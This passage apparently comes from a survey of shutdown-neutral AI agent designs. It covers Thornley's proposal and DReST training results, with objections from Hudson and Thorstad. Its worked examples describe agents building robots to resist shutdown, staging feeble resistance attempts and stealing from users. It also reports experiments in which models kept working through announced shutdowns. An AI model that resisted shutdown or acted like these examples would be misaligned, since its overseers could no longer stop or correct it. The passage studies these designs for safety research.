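Thornley argues that neutral agents have an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs because they need not make long-term investments when they are extremely likely to be shut down before the investments pay off. This is true only if the trained weights already reflect the high chance of shutdown. In Thornley's investment example, the agent can earn 1 now, or nothing now and 3 later if it is still running. With equal weights, taking the money now scores 1 and investing scores 1.5, so the agent invests. It would still invest if it learned that a shutdown was 99 percent likely to come first, even though investing would then return only 0.03 on average.

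Thornley suggests giving early shutdown a small weight so that the agent makes long-term plans. In the workshop, a weight of 0.02 leads the agent to start the long job even when a press is 99.9 percent likely, with an expected loss of about 20. The same weight makes the stop test worthless. Evidence can change the agent's beliefs but not its weights. A weight large enough to make the agent careful would make it too cautious on ordinary days.

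Hudson objects to Thornley's 2025 proposal on similar grounds, writing that it treats very small probabilities of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose a command has arrived and the agent has a one in a thousand chance of continuing to run. It can tidy up, which is worth 1 only if it stops, or start a project, which is worth 2 only if it continues. If the agent weights stopping and continuing equally, tidying up scores 0.5 and the project scores 1, so it starts the project. The agent is treating its chance of continuing as one in two, so "guaranteed" overstates this case. But with 99 possible later running times, each weighted the same as stopping now, the agent would put 99 percent of the weight on surviving.

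The objection is right about how the agent prepares. It is less convincing about resistance to shutdown, because an agent that spent resources on surviving would still do worse for any given running time. Hudson's own agent, which plans as though it had refused the shutdown, would also start the project.

### Running time as evidence

The rule conditions on the running time and does not intervene on it. This has one clear benefit over causal indifference, which is that a neutral agent still learns from the shutdown signal. In the earlier fire example, an agent that receives the signal raises its estimate of the probability of a fire from 0.01 to 0.05, as an ordinary agent would, and, if it still has time, inspects.

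Conditioning also brings back the problem of managing the news, as it did for Arbital's agent with fixed weights. Thornley gives the example of an agent that earns 2 in its first two steps. Depending on a coin, it then either runs a third step that earns nothing or has a chance of earning 3 more. In the second case, the operator will probably shut it down before it can earn the 3. The agent can build a robot that resists the shutdown in that case only. More of the longer runs then earn the extra 3, which raises their average from 2.5 to about 3.33, while the average for the shorter runs stays at 2. If the agent weights the two averages equally, it would give up as much as 0.42 to build the robot.

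Thornley replies that the agent has to commit to resisting before the coin lands, since afterwards it would no longer benefit from resisting. Designers can penalize such commitments, and with a penalty of 1 the agent doesn't build the robot. The least penalized way to commit will probably also be an open one that people notice. This reply seems reasonable, but the forecast was useful only because the agent could commit, so penalizing commitment also discourages the agent from using the forecast.

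Another difficulty is that surviving an attempt to resist shutdown may be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the paperclip maker would conclude that it could make 10 clips if it resisted and survived, but would make only 3 if it allowed the shutdown and survived. With equal weights, resisting scores 5 and allowing scores 2. Thornley points out that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent would then conclude that it could make 11 clips, it prefers the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Thornley also expects the effect to fade as the agent learns how powerful it is.

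### Training agents to vary their running time

Unlike most designs in this literature, this one comes with a training method. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward called DReST, which is lower when an agent repeats a running time. They tested it on simple agents, each trained on a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

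In these gridworlds, an agent collects coins before a time limit and can step on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ pays

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $a$ counts how often the agent has already chosen its current running time, $k$ is the number of running times available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Take $\lambda = 0.9$ and two running times. An agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 of the basic reward for a third long run, and 1.11 times the basic reward for a short one. Because it can't remember what it did, it does best by choosing at random and then collecting as much as it can in the time it has.

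Cullen and colleagues measure both habits. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the running time it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of running time,

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

which is 1 for an even split between two running times and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. An agent that always presses the delay button and then collects everything it can is perfectly useful and not at all neutral.

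The researchers trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They also trained language models on 400 prompts, each describing a similar situation in words and offering five courses of action.

| Trained agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, gridworlds | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, gridworlds | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

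The gridworld agents were more useful than agents trained on the ordinary coin reward, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly reduced overfitting. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between two running times, and 0.96 to about 62 to 38.

Choosing randomly between running times is only the first step in Thornley's argument. The important property in deployment is that the agent refuses to sacrifice anything to change how long it runs, and the scores for usefulness and neutrality don't measure this.

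The gridworld agents see the whole grid, and the prompts state where the coins are and what the button does. Neither setting has any information for an agent to buy, so the prices in the workshop are still untested predictions from the scoring rule.

### What neutrality loses

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one grid, pressing the delay button extends the run from two steps to five and lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it every time, while a DReST agent presses it half the time. Designers can make the loss arbitrarily large by adding coins that the agent can reach only in a long run. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same time.

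Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he is jailed. The tax-dodger ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, paying a shady character to protect your windscreen, and replies that the reasoning fails in that case because you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A neutral agent has no such preference between long and short runs, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

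A neutral agent's user may still lose a great deal. In Thornley's example, an agent that makes money for its user can work for 1 or steal for 2, and will earn another 100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before that step is 1 percent if it works and 99 percent if it steals. Working is worth 100 to the user on average and stealing is worth 3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing yields 1 more whether the agent is shut down early or keeps running. It also wouldn't spend any money to find out that stealing gets agents shut down.

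Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and repeat this for every fault they find. That is a fair answer for faults that people survive and notice. But the operator has to discover each one, because the agent gains nothing from knowing what the operator would object to.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem justifies the tax. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request can likewise be evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want will prefer complying with a request to defying it. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike meddling with the shutdown button, but doubted that the dislike would be general and strong enough. Thorstad replies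 that this special training is necessary only if the agent otherwise disregards people.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews give some support to this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that three of thirteen models kept working through an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind either told three leading models exactly how to comply or explained the reason for the shutdown. Thorstad rejects another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, because it assumes that training does not constrain behaviour in new situations at all. For comparison, a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

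These arguments make shutdown resistance look less inevitable. They are weakest in the case the shutdown button is meant for, when an agent has badly wrong values or a wrong model of its operator.

Thorstad argues for letting agents encourage shutdown requests when their work would lead to catastrophe, and this argument is a more serious objection to neutrality. In the toxic fumes example, testing the air and reporting the result is worth 7 to the operator. It is worth 0 to a neutral agent whose utility function omits fumes, because the report changes only how likely the agent is to be stopped. Designers could add a reward of 1 for an accurate report in runs of every length. The agent would then give up as much as 1 to test the air and report, and would still have no preference about whether the operator pressed the button. But the designers would have to think of the fumes, or a category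 that includes them, before the agent did.
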